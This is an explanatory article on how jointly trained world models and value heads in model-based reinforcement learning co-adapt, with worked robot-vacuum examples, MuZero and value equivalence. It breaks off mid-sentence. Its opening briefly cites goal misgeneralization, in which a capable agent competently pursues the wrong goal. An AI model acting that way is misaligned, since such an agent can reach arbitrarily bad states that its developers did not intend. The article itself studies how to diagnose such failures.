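# Co-adaptation of world models and value functions trained together

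## The parts of a model-based agent and how joint training ties them together

A model-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Such agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many of them simultaneously learn a world model, which predicts what follows an action, and a value function, which scores how good the outcome is. When such an agent does badly in a new situation, did it predict wrongly or value wrongly, and could an engineer tell by inspecting each module separately?

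The two failures need different repairs and carry different risks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish agents that stop acting competently in new conditions from agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. They argue that incompetence causes accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. They add that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding its reward. If one module of a trained agent held its understanding of dynamics and another its understanding of reward, a failure could be diagnosed by checking each module separately. But the modules usually train together, and they can adjust to each other's particular outputs until each works well mainly with its training partner, which researchers call co-adaptation.

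### From observation to action

A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for every gram of dust it picks up can illustrate the parts of a model-based agent. The encoder is a network that turns an image from the robot's camera into a list of numbers called the latent state. The dynamics model takes the latent state and an action, such as moving half a metre forward, and predicts the next latent state. The reward head predicts the immediate reward, which here is the dust that this one move will collect. These three parts usually make up the world model. The value head, or critic, predicts the total future reward from a state, which here is all the dust the robot will still collect before its battery runs out. The policy, or actor, picks the action.

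*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent for simulated robot control with these same five parts. Its policy only proposes actions. To choose one, a planner samples many short action sequences, runs each through the dynamics model, and adds the predicted rewards to the value head's estimate for the last predicted state. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. So during planning the value head scores latent states that the dynamics model has produced, and its outputs for real states matter only indirectly.

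If the vacuum cleaner is moved to a new flat and spends the afternoon pushing at the fringe of a rug, the dynamics model may be predicting that the robot will roll over the fringe to the dusty floor beyond, or the value head may be giving fringe the score it should give dust. An observer would see the same behaviour in either case.

### The value function and the Bellman equation

How much a state is worth depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the definition includes the policy. In the form that He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, use, it reads:

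$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; \pi,\; s_0=s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ is the number of steps since the start, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all random outcomes, and the part after the bar means "given that the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$".

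Nobody can wait for infinitely many rewards, so learning algorithms rely on a recursion: the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. This is the Bellman equation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in matrix form, and for a single state it becomes:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

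$\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. If the vacuum cleaner picks up 2 grams now and the next state is worth 10, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the present state is worth $2+0.9\times 10=11$.

The reward head estimates $R$, the encoder and dynamics model together estimate $p$, and the value head estimates $V$. Because $p$ and $V$ enter the equation only as a product, summed over next states, errors in $p$ can compensate for errors in $V$ and leave the sum correct.

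The agent learns from experience by replacing the sums with a single observed step. The temporal-difference error is the target, $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, minus the current estimate, $V(s_t)$. If the value head outputs 9 and the target is 11, the error is 2 and training raises the estimate.

### How an error in one module changes another

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the gap between the output and a target as a single number, the loss. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training adjusts every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

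An error in the value head's output can also change the dynamics model, even when the dynamics model's prediction is correct. Suppose the latent state is a single number, $z=1$. The dynamics model multiplies it by a weight $m=2$ and correctly predicts that the next latent state is 2, which is what the encoder outputs when given the real next image. The value head multiplies this prediction by its own weight $w=3$ and outputs 6, while the target is 8. With the loss $L=\tfrac12(wmz-8)^2$, the slope for $w$ is $-4$ and the slope for $m$ is $-6$. A step of size 0.05 moves $w$ to 3.2 and $m$ to 2.3, which raises the output to 7.36, closer to the target. The error came entirely from the value head, whose weight should have been 4, but the step changed the dynamics model's weight more, and the model now predicts 2.3 instead of 2.

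The chain rule of calculus gives the reason:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat v}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial \hat z}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial m}$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state and $\hat v$ the value head's output. The middle factor is a property of the value head; in the example it equals $w$. The direction in which the dynamics model changes thus depends on the value head's weights at that moment, whatever they are. An encoder further back receives the same kind of correction, through one more factor.

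A stop-gradient cuts this chain. This instruction in the training code passes a number forward unchanged but sets the slopes behind it to zero. If it is placed between the dynamics model and the value head in the example, $m$ stays at 2 and repeated steps move $w$ to 4, where both modules are right.

Everything depends on where a designer puts it. For one time step, and without the factor that discounts later steps, the TD-MPC2 loss is:

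$$\lVert d(z_t,a_t)-\mathrm{sg}(h(s_{t+1}))\rVert^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)$$

Here $h$ is the encoder, $d$ the dynamics model and $\mathrm{sg}$ the stop-gradient. The first term pulls the predicted latent state towards the encoder's output for the actual next observation. The other two are cross-entropies ($\mathrm{CE}$), one between predicted and received reward and the other between the predicted value $\hat q_t$ and its temporal-difference target $q_t$. The stop-gradient keeps the encoder from lowering the first term by making its own target easier to predict, for example by mapping every image to the same latent state. The value head's errors can still affect the encoder and dynamics model, because Hansen and colleagues minimise all three terms together over the encoder, dynamics model, reward head and value head. A stop-gradient in an agent's loss therefore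 doesn't show that its value head is isolated. In this agent, only the policy has a loss that changes just its own weights.

The first term counters this pull. In the one-number example, it would return $m$ to 2 while $w$ went on to 4. A real value head cannot fit every state exactly, so both terms can keep pulling on the dynamics model. Some designers want the value head's pull to be strong. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), a later member of the same family, trains its reward and value heads mainly on latent states rolled out by the dynamics model, so their errors propagate back through that model. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals from recorded data, trains its encoder, dynamics model and value function jointly on value prediction. Its stated aim is to move predictions towards the set of states with the right value, rather than to predict states perfectly. *Mastering Atari with Discrete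 World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV2, an agent that does the opposite and holds its world model fixed while the actor and critic learn.

A stop-gradient makes the adaptation one-sided but doesn't end it, because the critic still learns on the world model's outputs and can adjust to their quirks. The critic also affects the world model through data. It influences which actions the agent takes, those actions determine what the agent observes, and the world model trains on those observations.

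### Three senses of "separable"

An agent's world model and value function can be separate in several senses. In the weakest sense, they have different weights. In a stronger sense, each is accurate on its own: the dynamics model predicts the state that actually follows, and the value head outputs the true expected reward for the state it receives. They can also be separate in the sense that an engineer can replace either one with another that does the same job, and the agent performs as well as before.

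Using different weights doesn't guarantee either of the other two. After its single training step, the one-number agent still has separate weights $m$ and $w$, but neither is correct, and replacing 2.3 with the true value, 2, lowers the output from 7.36 to 6.4, which is further from the target.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found a similar gap in trained networks. They built pairs of 25-neuron modules and showed each module a different image of a handwritten digit. Each module had to recognise its own digit and, ideally, learn one bit about the other, which was whether the two digits had the same parity. They varied the number of connections between the modules and measured specialisation in two ways, by disabling modules and by training a probe on each one (a small extra network that tries to extract information from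 a frozen network). Even with only about a ninth of the possible connections, the modules specialised weakly, and the measures rose sharply only near complete separation. Specialisation also failed to appear when the two digits were strongly correlated in the training data. These are toy networks on a single shared task, and an agent's dynamics model is under more pressure to specialise when it has its own loss. The correlation result looks harder to avoid, because training on such data gives no incentive to keep the two jobs separate.

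Conversely, functions can be separable even when they share every neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociations, in which disabling one part harms only function A and disabling another harms only function B. In one type of recurrent network, disabling chosen neurons produced no double dissociation, and the separation index was 0.00. The index rose to 0.47 when they instead disabled directions in the joint activity of all the neurons, which they found with a linear change of coordinates. The boundaries in an architecture diagram are therefore a poor guide both to which functions are separable and to which are not.

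Training choices also affect how well probes can read a model's internal states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares language networks that learn to predict their own next internal state and differ only in the placement of stop-gradients. Probes read the internal states best when stop-gradients were applied to both the target state and the output head.

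### Where the word "co-adaptation" comes from

The term "co-adaptation" entered deep learning through work on overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data but worse on new data. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) used it for a feature detector that helps only when several specific others are present. Their method, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with probability one half on every training example, so that no unit can depend on any particular other unit. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best standard network without special tricks had made 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels.

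*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains co-adaptation in terms that apply directly to agents. The gradient moves each unit in the direction that reduces the final loss given what all the other units are doing, so units may change in ways that "fix up the mistakes of the other units". The paper compares two networks of 256 hidden units that learned to reproduce images of digits, one trained with dropout and one without. Both reproduced new images about equally well. The units trained with dropout picked out edges, strokes and spots, while no single unit in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful. The researchers judged this by looking at pictures of the features, and dropout has other effects that could explain its lower error, such as averaging over many networks. The comparison still shows that networks with nearly equal outputs can be organised very differently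 inside.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured the effect on whole layers. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those on the same half again. The only difference was that the upper layers now learned on top of finished lower layers instead of alongside them.

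The new network matched the original's accuracy of 62.5% when one or two layers were frozen. It did worse with three to six frozen layers, most clearly at four and five, though the loss nearly disappeared as the frozen layers extended close to the output. There was no drop when the copied layers could keep learning. The frozen features contained enough information, since the original upper layers had reached 62.5% with them, but training new upper layers from scratch failed to rediscover how to use them. Yosinski and colleagues called these "fragile co-adapted features". When they transferred layers between networks trained on different halves of the data, lost co-adaptation accounted for most of the drop at layers three to five, and over-specialised features accounted for most of it at six and seven. They tested only one architecture and four random splits, and each network took nine and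 a half days of computing.

Later papers mostly used the finding to give practical advice about what to freeze and when. *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition* (2019) found less co-adaptation when the old and new tasks were similar. *Egeria* (2022) reported that freezing layers too early to save computation could lower accuracy by nearly 2%.

### Freezing, retraining and swapping

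Experimenters freeze a module of an agent by holding its weights fixed while the other modules keep learning. This tests whether the rest of the agent needs that module to keep adjusting. If a frozen world model supports a good policy on a new task, its predictions did not have to adapt to the new task's values.

Retraining a module means training it again from random weights while its partners stay frozen. This tests whether the partners' outputs contain the information a new module needs, in a form it can learn to use. Success is weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem, because a new value head will fit the frozen dynamics model's errors just as the old one did. If retraining fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present but hard to relearn, as with the middle layers of the ImageNet networks.

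Swapping a module means replacing it, without further training, with either the true value of its output or its counterpart from another training run. Replacing the dynamics model's prediction with the encoding of the real next state measures how much the model's error affects the agent's performance, given its other modules. If performance falls after this replacement, the other modules had adapted to the error. Using a counterpart from another run tests whether the other modules depend on the particular one they were trained with, but this swap can also fail simply because two runs may encode the same facts in different internal coordinates. In the ImageNet experiment, Yosinski and colleagues took the right precaution by putting a network's own layers through the same procedure. They subtracted the resulting performance loss before attributing any damage to layers from another network.

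## A worked example: two wrong parts that give a right answer

When the latent state is a single number, the effects of freezing, retraining and swapping can be worked out with arithmetic. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner stands in a hallway and its encoder maps place B to $x=0$ and place C to $x=1$. The robot would collect 5 grams of dust starting from B and 2 starting from C, so the true value is $5-3x$. Its value head has instead learned $6-4x$, which is correct for C but 1 gram too high for B.

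Going left leads to B, at $x=0$, but the dynamics model predicts $x=0.25$. For simplicity, the move collects no dust and there is no discounting, so the robot's estimate for going left is the head's output at the predicted state. That output is $6-4\times 0.25=5.0$, which equals the true value of going left.

Training the head only on predicted states would produce this match. If the dynamics model predicts C correctly, the head's training targets are 5 at $x=0.25$ and 2 at $x=1$, and the only straight line through those two points is $6-4x$. The head has learned the values of the dynamics model's predicted states, and its error at B is a by-product. Errors in two modules that cancel in this way are called compensating errors.

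### Repairing one part

Replacing either part with the truth gives four combinations, with these estimates for going left:

| | Learned head, $6-4x$ | True head, $5-3x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, $x=0.25$ | 5.0 | 4.25 |
| True dynamics, $x=0$ | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose the robot could go to the kitchen instead, which it correctly values at 5.5 grams. The trained robot values going left at 5.0, so it correctly chooses the kitchen. With perfect dynamics but the same value head, it values going left at 6.0, goes left, and collects half a gram less. If the kitchen is worth 4.6 grams instead, the trained robot goes left and collects 5. With a perfect value head but the same learned dynamics, it values going left at only 4.25, chooses the kitchen, and collects 0.4 grams less.

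Perfect dynamics do harm only when the kitchen is worth between 5 and 6 grams, and a perfect head does harm only when the kitchen is worth between 4.25 and 5 grams. An engineer who tested either repair against a kitchen worth 3 grams would see nothing wrong. Repairs can backfire in real systems too. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an image-captioning program that wrote a worse caption after a correction to its list of detected objects.

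Retraining one part with the other frozen does not reveal the error either, because the new part learns the same error as the one it replaced. A new head trained on the frozen dynamics model's predictions learns $6-4x$ again. A new dynamics model trained only on value targets, through the frozen head, learns to predict $x=0.25$, since that is where $6-4x=5$.

Adding up the errors of the separate parts would also mislead, because the head alone causes an error of 1 gram and the dynamics model alone causes an error of 0.75 grams, but together they cause none. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) similarly argues that mathematical bounds that add a reward error to a dynamics error are too pessimistic, since predicting a wrong state need not be catastrophic if the reward attached to it is still reasonable.

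### Splitting the error between the parts

Take the version with two true parts as the baseline. Putting in the learned head raises the estimate from 5.0 to 6.0, an effect of $+1$. Putting in the learned dynamics model lowers it to 4.25, an effect of $-0.75$. These add up to $+0.25$, but the robot with both learned parts has an error of 0. The remaining $-0.25$ is the interaction:

$$0=\underbrace{(+1)}_{\text{head}}+\underbrace{(-0.75)}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{(-0.25)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

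The interaction has two equally good explanations. The head's error is $(6-4x)-(5-3x)=1-x$, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.75 grams when the dynamics model moves the predicted $x$ from 0 to 0.25. This explanation attributes the quarter-gram difference to the dynamics model. The other attributes it to the head's steeper slope, because the dynamics error lowers the output by 0.75 grams under the true head, with slope $-3$, and by 1 gram under the learned head, with slope $-4$. The interaction is the product of the slope error, $-1$, and the position error, 0.25, so neither error alone accounts for it.

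Analysts who explain errors in business forecasts face the same problem. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give the example of a model that predicts a price of \$2 and sales of 16 units when the truth is \$1 and 10 units. The revenue forecast of \$32 is \$22 too high. Correcting the price first attributes \$16 of the gap to price and \$6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes \$10 to price and \$12 to volume. Each order assigns the whole interaction to the part corrected first. In the vacuum cleaner, repairing the dynamics first assigns $-1$ to the dynamics and $+1$ to the head, while repairing the head first assigns $+0.75$ to the head and $-0.75$ to the dynamics.

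Mei and Lin recommend averaging over all orders of repair. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here it gives the head $+0.875$ and the dynamics model $-0.875$. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
- parts with interchangeable roles get equal shares;
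- the shares for the sum of two results are the sums of the shares for each;
- a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.

This removes the dependence on order, but dividing the interaction evenly is a convention. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) makes the same point about climate simulations, where the split into separate effects and interactions is unique but assigning an interaction to single factors requires a further rule.

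An engineer also can't use the Shapley value to tell which module is worse. When two errors cancel exactly, their shares must add up to zero, so the shares are equal and opposite whatever the modules are like. The engineer can't use 0.875 to predict the effect of any repair either. Making the dynamics perfect raises the trained robot's estimate by 1, or by 0.75 if the head is already perfect.

Which module is at fault also depends on what the engineer measures. Suppose the measure is grams lost through bad choices. When the kitchen is worth 5.5, the Shapley value assigns a loss of 0.25 grams to the head and an equal credit to the dynamics model. When the kitchen is worth 4.6, it assigns a loss of 0.2 grams to the dynamics model and an equal credit to the head. The trained robot loses nothing in either case.

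### The same robot in other coordinates

Suppose a second robot uses a latent scale twice as large. B stays at 0, C moves to 2, the dynamics model predicts 0.5 for going left, and the head becomes $6-2x$. The estimate for going left is still $6-2\times 0.5=5.0$, and every other prediction is also unchanged. But if the second robot is given the first one's head, $6-4x$, its estimate for going left drops to 4.0, and it goes to the kitchen worth 4.6.

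A failed swap does not prove an error in either part, because the borrowed head fails even when neither robot has any errors. A flawless first robot has the head $5-3x$, and a flawless second robot has $5-1.5x$. With the first robot's head, the second robot values C at $5-3\times 2=-1$ grams of dust instead of the correct $5-1.5\times 2=2$.

This is coordinate freedom, and it holds for latent states with any number of dimensions. Zhou (2026), in *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, gives the general form. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and rewrite the encoder $h$, the dynamics model $d$, the reward head $R$ and the value head $V$ as follows:

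$$h_M(s)=M\,h(s),\qquad d_M(z,a)=M\,d(M^{-1}z,a)$$
$$R_M(z,a)=R(M^{-1}z,a),\qquad V_M(z)=V(M^{-1}z)$$

The new encoder maps each latent state $z$ to $Mz$. The new dynamics model multiplies by $M^{-1}$, applies the old dynamics and multiplies the result by $M$, so each imagined path is the old path multiplied by $M$. Both heads first multiply their input by $M^{-1}$. Every action sequence therefore gets the same score as before, and a planner makes the same choices. A value head taken from the original agent doesn't multiply by $M^{-1}$, so it computes $V(Mz)$ instead of $V(z)$. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that predictions stay the same under any invertible change of latent coordinates, including nonlinear ones.

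Coordinates can still matter while an agent is learning. Zhou trained two kinds of agent with the same information about how much pairs of histories differ. The first kind had to place its latent states at matching distances, while the second only needed latent states from which a separate decoder could recover those distances. In a grid world with a goal position not used in training, the first kind succeeded in 79.8% of episodes and the second in 51.4%. The decoder also added parameters and another path for gradients, so the geometry may not explain the whole gap.

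Some training constraints limit how much the lat-space coordinates can change. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) considers systems in which the average next state is a linear function of state and action. Under its assumptions, predicting the next latent state while holding the latents to a Gaussian distribution leaves only rotations and reflections possible. If the latent were a single number $x$, it could be flipped to $-x$ but not doubled. A value head that was exact for $x$ would then value C at $5-3\times(-1)=8$ if it were used with the flipped latent. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) notes that costs unaffected by rotations and reflections carry over to the learned latent space unchanged. This includes distance to a goal but not a value head that slopes in one direction.

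The freedom to choose latent coordinates is harmless only when all the parts use the same ones. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns its encoder and dynamics model by predicting costs, which stay the same when the latent space is rotated or flipped. They found that the encoder and dynamics model can therefore end up in different orientations while one-step cost predictions remain correct. The mismatch causes errors when the dynamics model receives its own output as input. Tian and colleagues fit an extra matrix to align the two, and suggest predicting several steps ahead as another remedy.

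### An error with no symptom

A dynamics model can also be wrong while everything else is right. Suppose the robot has a second latent number, $y$, and there is another place, D, that is worth 5 grams, like B. B is at $(0,0)$ and D is at $(0,1)$. Going left leads to B and going right leads to D, but the dynamics model predicts D for both. The value head is the true one, $5-3x$, which ignores $y$.

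Both estimates are 5.0, which is correct, so swapping in the true next state changes nothing. Value training doesn't correct this hidden error either, because the head's slope along $y$ is zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient that would move the prediction in that direction. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case, in which the value function depends on only some dimensions of the state and even a large model error in the others has no effect on the policy.

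Now someone cleans D, leaving only 1 gram there. The true value becomes $5-3x-4y$, and the head learns this function if it is retrained on encoded real states. The robot then estimates 1 gram for going left, which is still worth 5, and chooses the kitchen, which is worth 4.6. Only the head has changed since the robot last chose correctly, so an engineer might well blame it, but the head is correct and the fault was always in the dynamics model. Retraining the head on predicted states doesn't help, because it then gets targets of 5 and 1 at the same latent state. If both targets are equally common, minimizing squared error gives an estimate of 3 for both.

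Whether an error is hidden depends on which value functions the agent needs, an idea that researchers have formalised as value equivalence. *VPFlow* deliberately allows such errors. Its dynamics model had a latent prediction error orders of magnitude larger than that of a version that also learned to predict states, yet adding state prediction lowered the success rate. Part of the gap in latent error could come from a difference in scale, since doubling the latent scale quadruples a squared error. The drop in success is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that removing hidden errors can reduce performance on an agent's existing tasks.

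### Training terms that rule these out

Scoring the head on encoded real states exposes the compensating errors. At B the encoder outputs $x=0$, the head outputs 6 and the target is 5. Once training has moved the head to $5-3x$, the estimate for going left is 4.25 instead of 5, so the dynamics error becomes visible too. If gradients can flow back through the head, they push the prediction from 0.25 towards 0. If a stop-gradient blocks them, a flexible head could learn to output 5 at both $x=0$ and $x=0.25$. The head would then be right about every real place, but the dynamics error would remain, hidden because it no longer affects the value estimate.

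VPFlow's loss includes such a term, because it scores the encoded current state along with the predicted ones. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the DreamerV3 agent, gives the critic's main loss a weight of 1 and its loss on replayed real trajectories a weight of 0.3. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keeps this arrangement, training its critic on both imagined and replayed trajectories.

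A head trained only on real states has the opposite weakness, as with the estimate of 4.25 in the swap table. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, trained a head to predict how many steps separate two camera frames, using only encoded real frames. Its error was 3% higher on imagined states than on real ones with one world model, and 74% higher with another whose predictions were less accurate. Training on both kinds of state cut the 74% gap to 11%. Singh tested only one simple environment, with one training run per world model.

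To correct hidden errors, the loss needs a term that compares predicted latent states with encoded ones, like the first term of the TD-MPC2 loss. This term penalises the distance between $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ regardless of the two places' values. It works only if the encoder maps B and D to different latent states, since the term would be zero if both were mapped to $(0,0)$. DreamerV3 adds a loss for reconstructing the observation, which penalises such an encoder if the two places look different. As in the one-number agent, the comparison term also corrects compensating errors if the head is still learning.

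Neither term fixes the coordinates of the latent space, because a perfect agent satisfies both terms in any coordinates. To swap heads between two agents, an engineer has to give both agents the same frozen encoder or fit a map between their latent spaces.

| | Freezing | Retraining | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating errors | With value loss alone, nothing changes: the loss is already zero | A head retrained on predicted states returns to $6-4x$ and the estimate to 5.0; retrained on real states, it gives 4.25 | True dynamics give 6.0, a true head gives 4.25, and both together give 5.0 |
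| Coordinate freedom, two flawless robots | Nothing changes in either robot | A new head for the second robot learns $5-1.5x$ and is right | The first robot's head values C at $-1$ instead of 2 |
| Hidden error | No effect until the reward changes; then no head can give the right value for both actions from the frozen model's predictions | After the reward change, a head retrained on real states is correct, but the estimate for going left is 1 instead of 5 | True dynamics change nothing before the reward change; afterwards, with the retrained head, they restore the estimate to 5 |

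## MuZero: a dynamics model trained only through reward, value and policy

A loss term that compares predicted latent states with encoded ones would correct the vacuum cleaner's hidden errors, but DeepMind's MuZero, one of the best-known model-based agents, has no such term. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It learns board games and video games without starting from their rules. At Go it slightly outperformed AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program with the rules built in. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, against 1,921% for the best earlier agent.

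### Three networks and a search

MuZero's encoder is the representation function $h$, which turns recent observations into a latent state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and the immediate reward, so it combines the dynamics model and the reward head. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a value and a probability for each action, so it combines the value head and the policy.

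For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to its first step $t$, and then applies $g$ again and again to the actions that the agent really took. Researchers call this unrolling the model:

$$z_t^{0}=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (\hat r_t^{\,k},z_t^{k})=g(z_t^{k-1},a_{t+k-1}),\qquad (\hat p_t^{\,k},\hat v_t^{\,k})=f(z_t^{k})$$

The subscript marks the real step at which the encoding took place, and the superscript counts the imagined steps since then. After the first encoding the model receives no further observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues unrolled it for $K=5$ steps. The loss adds up three kinds of prediction error:

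$$L_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(\hat r_t^{\,k},r_{t+k-1})+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{v}(\hat v_t^{\,k},G_{t+k})+\ell^{p}(\hat p_t^{\,k},\pi_{t+k})\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term only keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The reward target is the reward that the agent received. The value target $G$ is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the sum of the next $n$ rewards plus an estimate $\nu$ of everything after them:

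$$G_t=\gamma^{n}\,\nu_{t+n}+\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}$$

Both $\nu$ and the policy target $\pi$ come from the search that MuZero runs before every move. Each simulation in this search starts at the encoded current state and follows actions through a tree of imagined states until it reaches an action that it has not yet tried there. Then $g$ predicts the new latent state and reward, $f$ predicts a value and a policy for that state, and the search updates the average return $Q$ of every action along the path. At each imagined state it follows the action with the highest score:

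$$Q(z,a)+\kappa\;\hat p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

$N$ counts how often the search has taken an action, and $\kappa$ is a weight that grows slowly with the number of visits. The first part favours actions that have turned out well so far. The second part favours actions that the search has rarely tried and that the policy network rates as likely. The network's output is called the policy prior when used this way. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks its real action at random, giving more weight to actions that the search visited more often. Each action's share of the visits becomes the policy target, and the average return at the root becomes $\nu$.

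### No target for the next state

This loss includes no target for the next latent state. The dynamics model learns where actions lead only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, backpropagated through the heads. Schrittwieser and colleagues left the target out on purpose. They write that the latent state need not match the environment's true state or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, and that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make planning accurate.

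The loss is stricter than it looks, though, because its value and policy terms start at $k=0$, so the same heads train on both encoded real states and predicted ones. Training on real states exposed the vacuum cleaner's compensating errors, but MuZero's heads are deep networks, flexible enough to give the right value for both the encoded and the predicted state. The predicted state therefore doesn't have to match the encoding of the real one. Hidden errors can also go uncorrected, as long as the true and predicted states have the same reward, value and policy targets, both at that step and over the remaining unrolled steps.

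The targets themselves also depend partly on the dynamics model. Rewards come from the environment, but the policy target comes from a search through the model's own predictions, as does $\nu$. An error in $g$ can therefore change the targets that later train $g$. Real outcomes limit this, most of all in board games, where the value target is simply the result of the game. (In random environments the loss has a further problem, since it may not recover the correct value function even with a perfect model, as *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) shows.)

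De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small MuZero agents with latent states of only four or eight numbers on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They then computed the latent states for a successful run in two ways, by encoding every real observation and by encoding only the first observation and unrolling $g$ from there. The two paths should have coincided, but the unrolled one repeatedly moved into a completely different region of the latent space across experiments.

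The drift did little damage. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by showing them the real state only once every few steps, so they had to act on predicted states in between. All of the agents still solved MountainCar with one real observation in every ten steps, although the test covered only one training run per variant. The heads had evidently learned to give usable outputs in both regions. Although its training targets were based only on reward, the encoder had also recovered much of the car's position and velocity, with some parts stretched or compressed.

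To remove the drift, de Vries and colleagues penalized the distance between predicted and encoded states, with a stop-gradient on the encoded state, much like the first term of the TD-MPC2 loss. On MountainCar, where rewards are rare, the agents learned faster with the penalty, and one variant could go 200 steps without a real observation. All variants reached the same final score. On CartPole, which gives a reward at every step that a pole stays balanced on a cart, the penalty had no clear benefit. Training without the encoded state as a target therefore seems to slow learning when rewards are rare, but the evidence comes from two very small problems.

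### Value equivalence

A model whose predicted states are wrong can still be right for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states and computes one step of the Bellman equation with it:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi,\;S'\sim p}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

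A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

Many wrong transition models pass because the next state enters only through the average of $v$. The vacuum cleaner's model that predicts D instead of B for going left passes because both places are worth 5 grams. If C is worth 2 grams and some place E is worth 8, a model that predicts C or E with equal probability also passes, because $0.5\times 2+0.5\times 8=5$.

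Now add a second function to $\mathcal{V}$, the values after someone has cleaned D and left only 1 gram there. The model that predicts D gives 1 instead of 5 under this function, so it is ruled out, while the coin-toss model remains. A third function that gives E a value of 4 and leaves B and C unchanged rules out the coin-toss model too, since its average falls to 3. Adding policies has a similar effect. If the only policy in $\Pi$ always goes left, the model can predict anything for going right.

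Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast the set shrinks. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and known rewards, $m$ policies and $k$ functions leave a set of transition models with dimension at most

$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\big),$$

provided that none of the policies or functions is redundant. (A function that is a weighted sum of the others, for example, rules out nothing new.) In a world of 10 states and 4 actions, a transition model has 360 free numbers. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200 dimensions, and four policies and ten functions leave only the true model. With a single policy the bound never falls below 300, however many functions one adds.

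The second paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drops the set of functions and requires only that each policy's long-run value comes out right:

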